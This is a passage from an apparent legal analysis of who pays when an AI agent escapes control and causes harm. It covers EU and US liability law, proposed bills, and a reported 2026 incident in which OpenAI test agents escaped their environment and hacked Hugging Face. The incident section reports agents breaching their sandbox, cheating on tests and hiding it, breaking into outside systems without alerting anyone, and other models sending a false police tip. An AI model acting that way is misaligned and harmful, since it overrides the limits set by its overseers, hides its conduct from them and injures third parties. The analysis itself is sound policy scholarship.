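If the directive doesn't apply, the families must rely on national law. French law makes people strictly liable for damage caused by things in their keeping, meaning things they use, direct and control. It is uncertain whether this rule covers software. In *Franck* (1941), France's highest court held that a man whose car had been stolen was no longer its keeper and so was not liable when the thief killed someone. A developer might argue that it, too, stopped being the keeper when its agent escaped, which would make loss of control a defence. The families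 would reply that the thief became the car's keeper, whereas nobody took over the agent.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Otherwise the families would have to prove fault, the European equivalent of negligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make such claims easier. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) notes that the proposal, like the product directive, responded to the difficulty injured people have in obtaining evidence about AI systems. The proposal would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did, but it would not have made anyone strictly liable.

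The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the file, objected to the withdrawal.

Fault-based claims therefore still depend on each country's own rules of evidence, which often give claimants much less access to a company's documents than American courts do. This limited access affects the hospital if it sues over lost income, and anyone suing a deployer that is not a manufacturer, such as the security company. It matters most in the original example, where the evidence of carelessness is inside a laboratory that may be exempt from the product directive and its disclosure rules.

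The AI Liability Directive would have closed only part of this gap. It did not require the AI to have been on the market, so the families could have asked a court to presume that a careless test setup caused the agent's behaviour. They would still have had to prove the carelessness. The disclosure rule would probably not have helped them, because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not cover a general hacking agent.

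### Irreversible harm in the AI Act

The AI Act leaves compensation to other laws. Under the July 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can fine a developer that builds an agent on its own model and breaks the Act, but the money goes to the Union's budget.

The Act does, however, distinguish between reversible and irreversible harm. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, lists four outcomes that make a malfunction a "serious incident":

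- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough to qualify, whether or not anyone regained control of the AI. Damage to infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. The nine-day disruption in Lyon was serious, but technicians restored the systems, so it would probably not qualify without the deaths. It might have qualified if the agent had permanently destroyed the hospital's only copy of its records.

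For hospitals this distinction may rarely matter. In draft guidance of 2025 the Commission counted even temporary impairment, and conditions that prolong a hospital stay, as serious harm to health, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Nine days without working computers would almost certainly do that to someone. The distinction matters more for a port or a railway, where a long shutdown could cost billions without injuring anybody. (The draft covers only high-risk systems, as the law firm Freshfields notes, but it interprets the same definition that applies to general-purpose models.)

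Irreversibility also appears in the rules for adding new uses to the Act's high-risk list, which already includes areas such as recruitment and education. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 7*, the Commission must consider how easily people can correct or reverse what a system does, but it may not treat harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as "easily corrigible or reversible". Even an illness that passes in a week therefore counts as hard to reverse. The Commission must separately consider whether a person can override the system and how many people it could affect, whereas definitions of loss of control often combine these three questions.

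The Commission must also consider whether EU law already gives people effective redress, not counting claims for damages. It therefore cannot leave a dangerous use unregulated just because victims could sue afterwards. These provisions do not determine who pays for a death, and the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027.

### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

Separate rules already apply to the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents to the AI Office. They can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they are complying. Every signatory must address four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

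According to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), signatories must assess these risks throughout a model's life, and may continue developing or using it only if they judge the risks acceptable. So before running the test, a signatory should consider whether its hacking agent might escape. If it did not, the families might try to use the omission to prove a defect under the product directive. The code is voluntary, so breaking it would not trigger the directive's presumption that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements. The duty to reduce systemic risks is mandatory, but the developer would argue that it is meant to protect society at large, not to prevent the deaths of individual patients.

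The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. If the developer noticed the escape and the break-ins on the first day, its first report would be due on the sixth day, before California, New York or Illinois would require a full report.

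Critics object that the legislature wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems and then applied it to models. In the Act, a model is a component, and a system is a working product built around it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the legal research institute LawAI, explains that lawmakers added the rules on models after ChatGPT's release but did not adapt the definition, so it fits poorly with the dangers the model rules address. "Property", for example, seems to mean physical objects, so a model could break into a company's computers without causing a serious incident. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* describes a related contradiction: the Act refers to "major accidents", in the plural, when it discusses models, but a single death meets the definition for systems.

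The Commission has tried to solve the problem through guidelines that interpret "serious incidents" to include serious cybersecurity breaches, such as a model copying itself out of a secure environment. The code has a similar rule, but neither binds the courts. LawAI finds the Commission's reading persuasive but wants the Commission to state clearly that developers must report attacks by their models, and to extend the reporting duty to loss of control itself.

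The definition is a smaller problem in Lyon, because three people died and an agent with tools is a system as well as a model. The developer could better argue that the Act did not apply at all, because it excludes research and testing before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Pistillo argues that the Act can cover a system that a company uses only internally, but he too would probably exclude testing before such use. On his reading, the Act would not apply to the Paris laboratory until its staff went beyond testing the agent and used it for ordinary work.

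LawAI suggests a broader approach that would require developers to report incidents that involve a purely internal model and have a substantial effect in the Union. This would cover the deaths in Lyon even if the test took place in San Francisco, but LawAI doubts that the present Act can support this approach.

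## Bills for mass casualties: strict liability or immunity

In Europe and the United States, the rules on compensation apply to a single death as well as to a hundred. Two bills written in 2026 apply only to mass casualties, and they start from nearly the same threshold, 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Above that threshold, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would make the developer of a frontier model pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), usually known as SB 3444, would instead have let a careless developer pay nothing if it had published certain safety documents. The ARCH Act is a model bill for any state to adopt, and SB 3444 failed in committee.

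### Dangerous things that escape

The ARCH Act builds on a rule from Victorian England. Contractors building a reservoir for John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, found old mine shafts under the site and did not seal them properly. In 1860 the water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands himself had not been careless, but in *Rylands v. Fletcher* the courts made him pay. Mr Justice Blackburn wrote in 1866 that someone who brings onto his land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" keeps it there at his own risk. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed in 1868 but limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land, which later judges took to mean unusual and dangerous ones.

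This is the closest traditional injury law comes to a rule about loss of control. The owner is liable because the thing escaped, and recapturing it is no defence. But the hospital families could not use the rule in England today, because in *Transco v. Stockport* (2003) the House of Lords treated it as a protection for land and confirmed that it does not cover death or personal injury.

American courts took the idea in a different direction. Most states now apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous activities", such as blasting, and allow claims for injury and death. Section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* lists six factors for judges to weigh:

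- how likely the activity is to cause harm;
- how serious the harm is likely to be;
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
- how common the activity is;
- whether it suits the place where the defendant carries it on; and
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The newer *Restatement (Third)* reduces these to two requirements. The activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Under either version, the defendant is strictly liable only for the kind of harm that makes the activity so dangerous. A blasting company is strictly liable if flying rock hits a passer-by, but not if its van knocks someone down on the way to the site.

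Neither version sets a minimum number of victims, and someone who uses explosives can be liable for a single broken window. If a judge decided that testing hacking agents was abnormally dangerous, three families could sue on the same terms as 120 families.

The hardest factor for the families to prove would be that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a rail car near Chicago, and the clean-up cost nearly $1 million. A federal appeals court refused to hold the shipper strictly liable, because careful maintenance would prevent such leaks and negligence law already gave companies a reason to be careful. In the hospital example, the agent got out through an internet connection that somebody could have closed. Stronger evidence of carelessness would weaken the families' argument that care would not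 have helped. They could argue in the alternative that a capable hacking agent would have found another way out.

Supporters of strict liability can cite *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), in which a trailer full of petrol broke loose from a truck and a 17-year-old driver died in the fire. Washington's Supreme Court applied strict liability, partly because such fires tend to destroy the evidence of what went wrong. An AI agent that deletes or falsifies its logs creates the same problem.

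### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil argues that training and deploying the most advanced models should carry strict liability, as blasting does. Nobody yet knows how to make these models reliably safe, so under negligence law a developer could follow the best available practice and owe nothing even if its model killed people. The victims would bear the losses from a risk that the developer chose to take for profit.

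Suppose that a developer takes every precaution a court would require, and its hacking test still has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that costs $600 million. The expected harm is $600,000. An engineer then thinks of a new monitoring method that would halve the risk for $200,000. Under negligence law the developer has no financial reason to pay for it, because no claimant could show that reasonable care included a method nobody else uses. Under strict liability the developer weighs the costs itself, using information that no court has. The method would save it $300,000 in expected damages, so it is worth buying. But if the test is worth only $400,000 to the developer, canceling it is cheaper, because the method and the remaining risk together cost $500,000.

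Weil told Politico that the "threat of liability" gives developers a reason to worry about such risks, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. He would add punitive damages for disasters too large for any company to pay for. Bills in New York and Rhode Island would also increase developers' liability.

One objection is that AI is too common to count as abnormally dangerous, since millions of people use it every day. Weil's supporters can answer that very few companies train frontier models, just as few companies store explosives. However, the *Restatement (Third)* treats electricity lines as in common use even where a single company runs them, because they reach almost every building. A chatbot that most households use seems similar, but a hacking agent running with its safeguards off does not.

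Another objection is that AI is too useful for strict liability. The older test lets judges consider an activity's value to the community, and finding security holes before criminals do is valuable. But blasting is also useful and is subject to strict liability, which does not prohibit an activity. The stronger version of this objection is that strict liability could discourage tests worth running, because the developer would pay for all the harm but keep only part of the benefit. For example, an agent might prevent $10 million of cyberattacks but earn its developer only $1 million. A subsidy could correct this, but a judge cannot award one.

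The most convincing objection is that frontier development is too varied to count as one activity. The same model can write a poem, check a tax return and break into a bank. Negligence law can handle this variety because courts examine what the developer did in each case. Under strict liability, a judge would have to decide which uses were abnormally dangerous, and the doctrine has worked best for narrow activities with an obvious physical danger. Weil's argument is therefore stronger for specific conduct, such as testing how well an unreleased agent can hack, than for frontier development as a whole.

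### What the ARCH Act would do

The ARCH Act would declare the "development, training, and release" of a frontier model abnormally dangerous, rather than leaving that decision to judges. In its summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute compares frontier development to blasting, storing explosives and handling toxic chemicals, and argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when only a few laboratories have access to the evidence.

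The developer would be strictly liable for "catastrophic harm", which means any of the following:

- the deaths of at least 100 people;
- substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure; or
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

If 120 patients died, their families would have to prove that the agent caused the deaths but not that the developer had tested it carelessly, and the developer could not use the agent's autonomy as a defense. The nine days would not matter either, because one of the Act's stated purposes is to give victims a remedy without proof of "negligence, defect, or absence of human control".

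The Act also seems to improve on product liability by covering the original version of the example, in which the developer was still testing the agent. The developer might argue that the phrase "development, training, and release" requires all three. But the next subsection makes the developer liable for all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier model and does not mention release.

The Act adds up the deaths that all of a developer's models cause over any 12-month period, even if they happen in separate events. A company whose models caused two deaths a week would reach 104 in a year and be strictly liable for all of them, while one death a week would leave it well below the threshold. Large companies are therefore more likely to reach the threshold. If two models are equally safe for each user, the one with ten times as many users will probably cause more deaths.

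The Act could later cover the three hospital deaths if the developer's models caused another 97 deaths over the following 11 months. The three families would then no longer need to prove negligence. They would have six years to sue from when they discovered the injury, or should have discovered it, so they could wait to see whether the total reached 100. But they would also have to prove that the developer's models caused the other 97 deaths, some of which might be disputed suicides in other states.

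#### Released weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot get them back, and anyone with enough computing power can run or alter a copy. Under the Act, the developer would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or derivative for five years after the release. If a company published its weights in March 2027 and criminals used an altered copy to kill 120 people in February 2032, the company could have to pay. The rule would not apply to the same attack in April 2032, even though the copies would still be beyond the developer's control.

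It is unclear whether families could then rely on the Act's general rule, which has no such time limit and does not require foreseeability. A developer would argue that the specific provision takes priority. The provision also refers to a "high-capability AI model", which the bill never defines, so a legislature would have to fix the wording.

#### Who pays

Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be liable, unless its contribution was too remote to be a proximate cause. If one frontier developer trained a base model and another retrained it to hack, they would be jointly and severally liable, and would divide the cost by how much each contributed to the harm. The definition of a developer includes anyone who controls a developer through "day-to-day managerial authority", so a founder who runs the company could arguably be personally liable.

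The Act would exempt independent deployers, distributors, cloud providers, end users and universities. In the commercial version of the hospital example, the families could not sue the security company that bought the agent under the Act, but they could still sue it for negligence, because the exemption does not affect other laws. The institute's companion product liability bill would let families collect from deployers as well. The Act's exemption exists because small companies can rarely test or repair a model that somebody else trained. But it also covers a customer that recklessly switched off the agent's safeguards, so the developer alone would face strict liability for what followed.

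Developers could not avoid this liability by contract. Suppose the security company had agreed to reimburse the developer for any claims arising from the agent. The Act would void that agreement, whether the companies signed it before or after the deaths. It would also override terms of service that force victims into arbitration.

Read literally, the ban on such contracts would also void the insurance that could pay victims of a catastrophe. It covers any provision requiring someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the Act, and an insurance policy does that. The institute presumably did not intend to ban insurance, and a sentence exempting insurers would solve the problem.

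### What SB 3444 would have done

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in February 2026. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, described it as an initiative of OpenAI. The bill defined a "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage to property rights, that a frontier model caused or "materially enabled." The definition also required that either someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

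The hospital case with 120 deaths fits the second description, because breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime and nobody told the agent to do it. So the bill would have protected developers in the situation that most people mean by loss of control. If an agent killed 100 people through an error that would not be a crime if a human made it, the bill would not have protected the developer, and the families could have sued for negligence as usual.

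A developer would have qualified for the shield if it met three conditions:

- it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- it had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model; and
- it had published a transparency report, summarising its risk assessments, when it released the model.

The developer could redact trade secrets from both documents. It could skip the documents if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

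A developer with a similar protocol was also deemed compliant if it agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice, or if it made an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation. Following another state's similar law was enough too. OpenAI had asked California for something similar in August 2025, in a letter to Governor Newsom, Lehane (2025), *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*.

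The conditions about release make it unclear whether the developer in the original hospital example would have qualified. A developer still testing its agent could not have published a report at the time of release, so it might not have qualified directly. But if it had signed the European code, it could have argued that it was deemed compliant without the report. The bill did not require anyone to check whether the developer had kept its commitments under the code.

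Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead without good reason. If nobody at the company noticed the open internet connection, the developer was careless and the shield would have protected it. If an engineer had warned a manager, who ran the test anyway, the developer was probably reckless and the families could have sued. Ramakrishnan worries about the incentive not to investigate, and the shield would have strengthened it, because an internal warning could have made the difference between owing nothing and owing hundreds of millions of dollars.

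### The case for a shield

Supporters of SB 3444 usually argued that rules should be consistent across states. According to PPC Land, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" that could cause friction without improving safety. Jarrett Catlin of the trade group TechNet told the Illinois hearing that small companies struggle to keep up with differing state laws, and that some companies might leave a state whose rules were out of line with those elsewhere. Consistency is a reasonable argument for accepting European or federal safety documents. But negligence law is already broadly similar from state to state, so the argument does not justify shielding a company that follows one set of rules from claims by the people it injures.

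A stronger argument for the shield is that the bill offered a bargain, in which a developer could have gained legal certainty by letting federal experts study its models before a disaster. Courts act only after people have died, and jurors who know how an accident happened may think a precaution was obvious even though nobody had thought of it before. American law already contains similar bargains. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients could not bring ordinary injury claims over the safety of a medical device that had passed the federal government's most demanding review. In 1986, Congress restricted lawsuits against vaccine makers, partly because several had stopped making vaccines.

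But SB 3444 gave the public much less in return. Federal officials decide whether such a device is safe enough to sell, whereas under this bill a developer could write its own protocol, or let an agency study its models without needing the agency's approval. The vaccine law also set up a fund for injured people. SB 3444 didn't, so 120 families could have lost their claims and received nothing. The bill would have been easier to defend if it had required independent approval and compensation from another source.

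Ordinary liability does little to prevent a catastrophe that costs more than the developer owns, such as a $200 billion disaster, and supporters could also argue for the shield on that ground. But the shield would have started at 100 deaths or serious injuries, which the largest developers could pay for. Charlie Bullock of LawAI suggested to Politico that making AI companies carry insurance would be a better step, because insurers would have to work out how large the risks are.

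Anthropic opposed the bill. Experts told Fortune (2026) that it set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass. By April Cunningham himself thought the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief from liability. According to Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026), Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in May that OpenAI did not support the shield and had said nothing about it when endorsing the rest of the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 315, the reporting and audit law that Illinois later passed. The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May without a vote (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026), and the bill will lapse when the legislature's term ends in January 2027.

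### Three deaths, 120 deaths and the line between

Three deaths on their own would fall below the threshold in both bills, so the families would rely on ordinary law. A hundred and twenty deaths would exceed it in both. The threshold's effect is clearest for death tolls close to it. This table assumes that each family's claim is worth $1 million, the accident meets no other threshold, and the developer has met SB 3444's conditions and was not reckless.

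| What happened | Negligence law alone | With the ARCH Act | With SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer, 99 deaths | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Careful developer, 100 deaths | $0 | $100 million | $0 |
| Careless developer, 99 deaths | $99 million | $99 million | $99 million |
| Careless developer, 100 deaths | $100 million | $100 million | $0 |

Under SB 3444, a careless developer would save $99 million if one more patient died. The bill counted deaths and serious injuries together, so a developer facing 95 death claims would have had good reason to prove that five surviving patients were seriously injured. Under the ARCH Act, the families would instead be trying to show that more people had died.

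The bills' casualty thresholds also differ. If 60 patients died and 60 others suffered serious injuries, SB 3444 could have shielded the developer, but the casualties would not meet the ARCH Act's thresholds of 100 deaths and 500 injuries. SB 3444 did not specify whether deaths from separate events counted together.

The three families might qualify under the ARCH Act in two ways besides the 12-month total. One is the clause on critical infrastructure, which covers anything whose disruption would have a "debilitating impact" on a state's public health. Losing one of Chicago's many hospitals for nine days would probably not qualify, but losing the only large hospital in a thinly populated state might. A disruption counts even if technicians later repair all the damage, whereas the EU's AI Act requires the disruption to be irreversible.

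The other comes from the drafting. The Act declares frontier development abnormally dangerous "within the meaning of the common law", without setting a minimum number of deaths, and elsewhere preserves all existing common law claims. The families could argue that a judge must therefore apply the traditional doctrine, which covers even a single death. The developer would reply that a threshold of 100 would be pointless if three deaths were enough. The institute's summary supports the developer's reading, because it describes frontier development as ultra-hazardous "only when a frontier AI model causes catastrophic harm".

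That limit is hard to justify under the doctrine the Act borrows. An activity is abnormally dangerous because of the risk it creates, and the risk of the hacking test was the same whether three patients died or 120. A threshold makes the bill easier to pass and meets the objection that strict liability would cover every trivial mistake a chatbot makes. But a rule limited to serious physical injury and death would also exclude trivial mistakes, and it would still cover the three families.

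### Federal proposals to limit state claims

Congress can preempt state law, meaning replace it with federal law. Several proposals would do this for AI, and their effect on the hospital families would depend largely on a few words in their text.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of June 2025 would limit injury claims by giving a developer immunity for errors that arise when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its AI to serve clients. According to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025), the developer would first have to publish a model card and key design specifications. Lummis argued that professionals should remain responsible for the advice they give. The bill, as reproduced on congress.wiki, would override state claims against an immune developer, except those based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional services.

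The RISE Act would not affect the hospital example, because no doctor was using the agent to treat anyone. It would apply if a doctor relied on a model that recommended ten times the safe dose. The patient's family could then sue the doctor but not the developer, even if the developer had tested the model carelessly. The immunity would not depend on the number of deaths. If the same error killed 120 patients who each had a different doctor, each family would have to sue a different doctor.

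Senate negotiators, including Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, have discussed a broader bill. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that it would create a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The bill would also let the government block unsafe models and stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

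A federal duty of care would directly help the families only if the bill let injured people sue over a breach. If only the government could enforce it, the families would still need state negligence law, and the part of the bill that overrides state laws might take that away. Two Supreme Court cases show how much the wording of that part matters. In *Riegel*, the statute displaced state "requirements", and the Court held that this included the duties behind ordinary injury claims. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a boat's propeller had killed a woman who fell overboard, and the federal statute displaced any state "law or regulation" on boat safety. The Court allowed her husband's claim, partly because those words suggested legislation rather than judge-made law and partly because the statute separately preserved common law claims. A sentence preserving those claims in the Senate bill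 would protect the hospital families. Without one, they could face years of argument over whether Congress had abolished their claims.

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill in October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their models. The government could block a release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. That threshold would not determine whether victims' families could claim compensation afterwards, however many there were. The Next Web reported the same month that the draft would also override some state laws, and that Anthropic called the wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The effect on injury claims will depend on the new wording.

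Other proposals differ widely in how much state law they would leave in place:

- In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules that expressly mentioned liability. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to one.
- Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would override certain state AI rules but let states give people more protection. Barnes & Thornburg think its clause preserving other laws may leave substantial room for general state laws, which could include ordinary negligence.
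- A House draft from June 2026, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

In October Trahan also released her own draft, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The hospital's patients are third parties because they never used the agent or agreed to its developer's terms.

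All the bills before Congress will lapse in early January 2027. Democrats won control of both chambers in November and are preparing bills on AI testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). That makes a broad federal liability shield less likely for now, although any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In a March 2026 policy framework, his administration asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, arguing that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development".

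## The Hugging Face break-in and the suits and bills that followed

Much of Congress's recent interest in AI liability dates from July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody reported an injury, so there was no wrongful death claim. But the break-in is the closest real event to the hospital example. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone, and lawyers disagree about whether the company is still liable.

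### How the agents escaped

OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could hack. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate hearing that the company launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700, or 7% of all the agents, took part in the Hugging Face break-in, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

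A later lawsuit gives a timeline, drawn largely from OpenAI's and METR's reports on the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises it:

- By 26 May, agents had found a way out of the test environment to the internet.
- On 26 June, they took control of an internal software tool.
- On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised tool offline. It resumed the tests two days later.
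- On 10 and 11 July, agents entered Hugging Face's systems and obtained confidential information. Within 13 hours they had high-level control of several groups of its servers.

OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that its agents were responsible, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

Painter testified that the break-in was "just an offshoot" of a larger effort by the agents to cheat on their tests and hide the cheating. Some agents called their own conduct "out of scope and unethical" in their recorded reasoning but did not try to notify a human. OpenAI had switched off the filters it uses in its commercial products to stop models from attempting dangerous hacking.

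The event fits the definition of loss of control used here, because the agents acted outside OpenAI's direction and the company could not immediately stop them, having not noticed what they were doing. OpenAI could shut the agents down afterwards, but it could not make Hugging Face's confidential information secret again, so some of the harm may have been irreversible even though nobody was hurt.

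Other cases soon came to light. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, writes that by late September there were reports of tens of thousands of possible examples of problematic behaviour by agents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by four nonprofits against five AI developers, lists several. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government healthcare database. One of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and another got around a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, also names Google and Meta among the companies whose models have carried out such hacks. None of these incidents is known to have injured anyone, though a false tip to murder detectives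 could easily lead to injury.

### Hacking laws and human intent

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime, among other things, to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and cause damage. Only the access has to be intentional. Prosecutors can convict a defendant who was merely reckless about the damage, and for a lesser offence they need not prove any fault about it.

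The difficulty in the Hugging Face case is therefore the access, because nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he would not rely on the act as it stands to bring a charge over these hacks.

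Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said at the Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the break-in would make them read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession.

The substitution matters because a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job, at least partly for the company's benefit. The employee's intent then counts as the company's. No such rule exists for software, even if an agent writes that it knows it is hacking. If the hackers had been human employees, OpenAI could still argue in its defence that it was a victim too, because they were trying to cheat on its own test.

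Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company could say it did not know its agents might do this, and that after the second or third incident a repeat is "at a minimum knowing". This is a good argument about carelessness but a weaker one about intent. A car rental company knows that some customers will drive drunk, but it does not intend any particular crash. Likewise, a developer can know that hacking agents sometimes escape without knowing that one is inside a hospital's computers. If it runs the test anyway without proper safeguards, its state of mind would usually be called reckless.

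English law has a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the relevant statute dates from 1990, and that it is unclear when, if ever, negligently or recklessly releasing a system that hacks others should be an offence.

Negligence claims avoid this problem because they do not require intent. But Hugging Face has not brought one, and the first lawsuit over the break-in relies on a hacking law.

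### LASST v. OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit legal group, sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said LASST sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not acting.

LASST alleges that OpenAI broke section 502 of California's Penal Code, which prohibits knowingly accessing other people's computers or data without permission. Only the owner or lessee of the computers or data can bring a civil suit under that section, and LASST is neither. LASST therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets claimants treat a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. A private claimant under that law can ask for an injunction or the return of money, but not damages.

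#### Standing

A private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must also have lost money or property. LASST says that its staff put aside other projects and spent dozens of hours briefing officials, advocacy groups and the public on the break-in. It can cite *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), in which California's Supreme Court held that staff time can count as a loss if an organisation spends it responding to a practice that threatens its mission, and not on preparing a lawsuit. OpenAI could reply that LASST is a group of lawyers that later sued over the break-in, so the briefings were part of preparing the lawsuit.

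#### Knowledge

LASST must also prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". According to Lotz, LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". It also relies on AB 316, the California law that prevents a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 may help less than LASST hopes. It bans defences based on the AI's autonomy, but OpenAI does not need one. LASST has to prove knowledge as part of its case, and OpenAI can say that nobody at the company knew. The ban also applies only where AI allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and LASST's own harm consists of hours that its staff chose to spend.

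That leaves willful blindness, which usually means that someone believed a fact was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. The most useful dates for LASST are 5 and 7 July. If its account is right, OpenAI knew something had compromised the internal tool but still restarted the tests three days before the break-in began. That may well have been careless. But to find willful blindness, a court would need evidence that someone suspected the agents would enter outsiders' computers and chose not to check, such as a message from an engineer who raised the possibility that week.

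LASST also argues, without relying on section 502, that making other people bear the consequences of unsafe decisions is an "unfair" practice even if it breaks no other law. This argument would avoid the question of knowledge, but California's courts have never agreed on a single standard for unfairness, so it is hard to predict how a judge would apply it to a laboratory test.

#### The order LASST wants

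LASST has asked the court to prohibit OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation, including through its agents. Such an order might change little, because if OpenAI's agents escaped again by accident, the company would say it had not acted knowingly, which is the same dispute as in the present case. LASST has also asked for a broader order against unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. That order could apply to how OpenAI runs its tests, and Whitmer hopes it would push the whole industry to change.

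OpenAI called the break-in "a serious incident" and the suit "completely without merit". As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the claim.

The four nonprofits that sued in November, with Whitmer as one of their lawyers, also rely on the Unfair Competition Law and may face the same questions about standing. State attorneys general have an easier route because they can generally enforce consumer protection laws without having lost anything themselves. Axios reports in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that more than a dozen of them have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the break-in. Alabama's attorney general has gone further and issued a subpoena, which his office announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

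### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, chaired the Senate hearing on 30 September. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. In an example close to the hospital case, he said that if agents "crash a hospital ER", the people who made them should be responsible (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). The next day he and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act.

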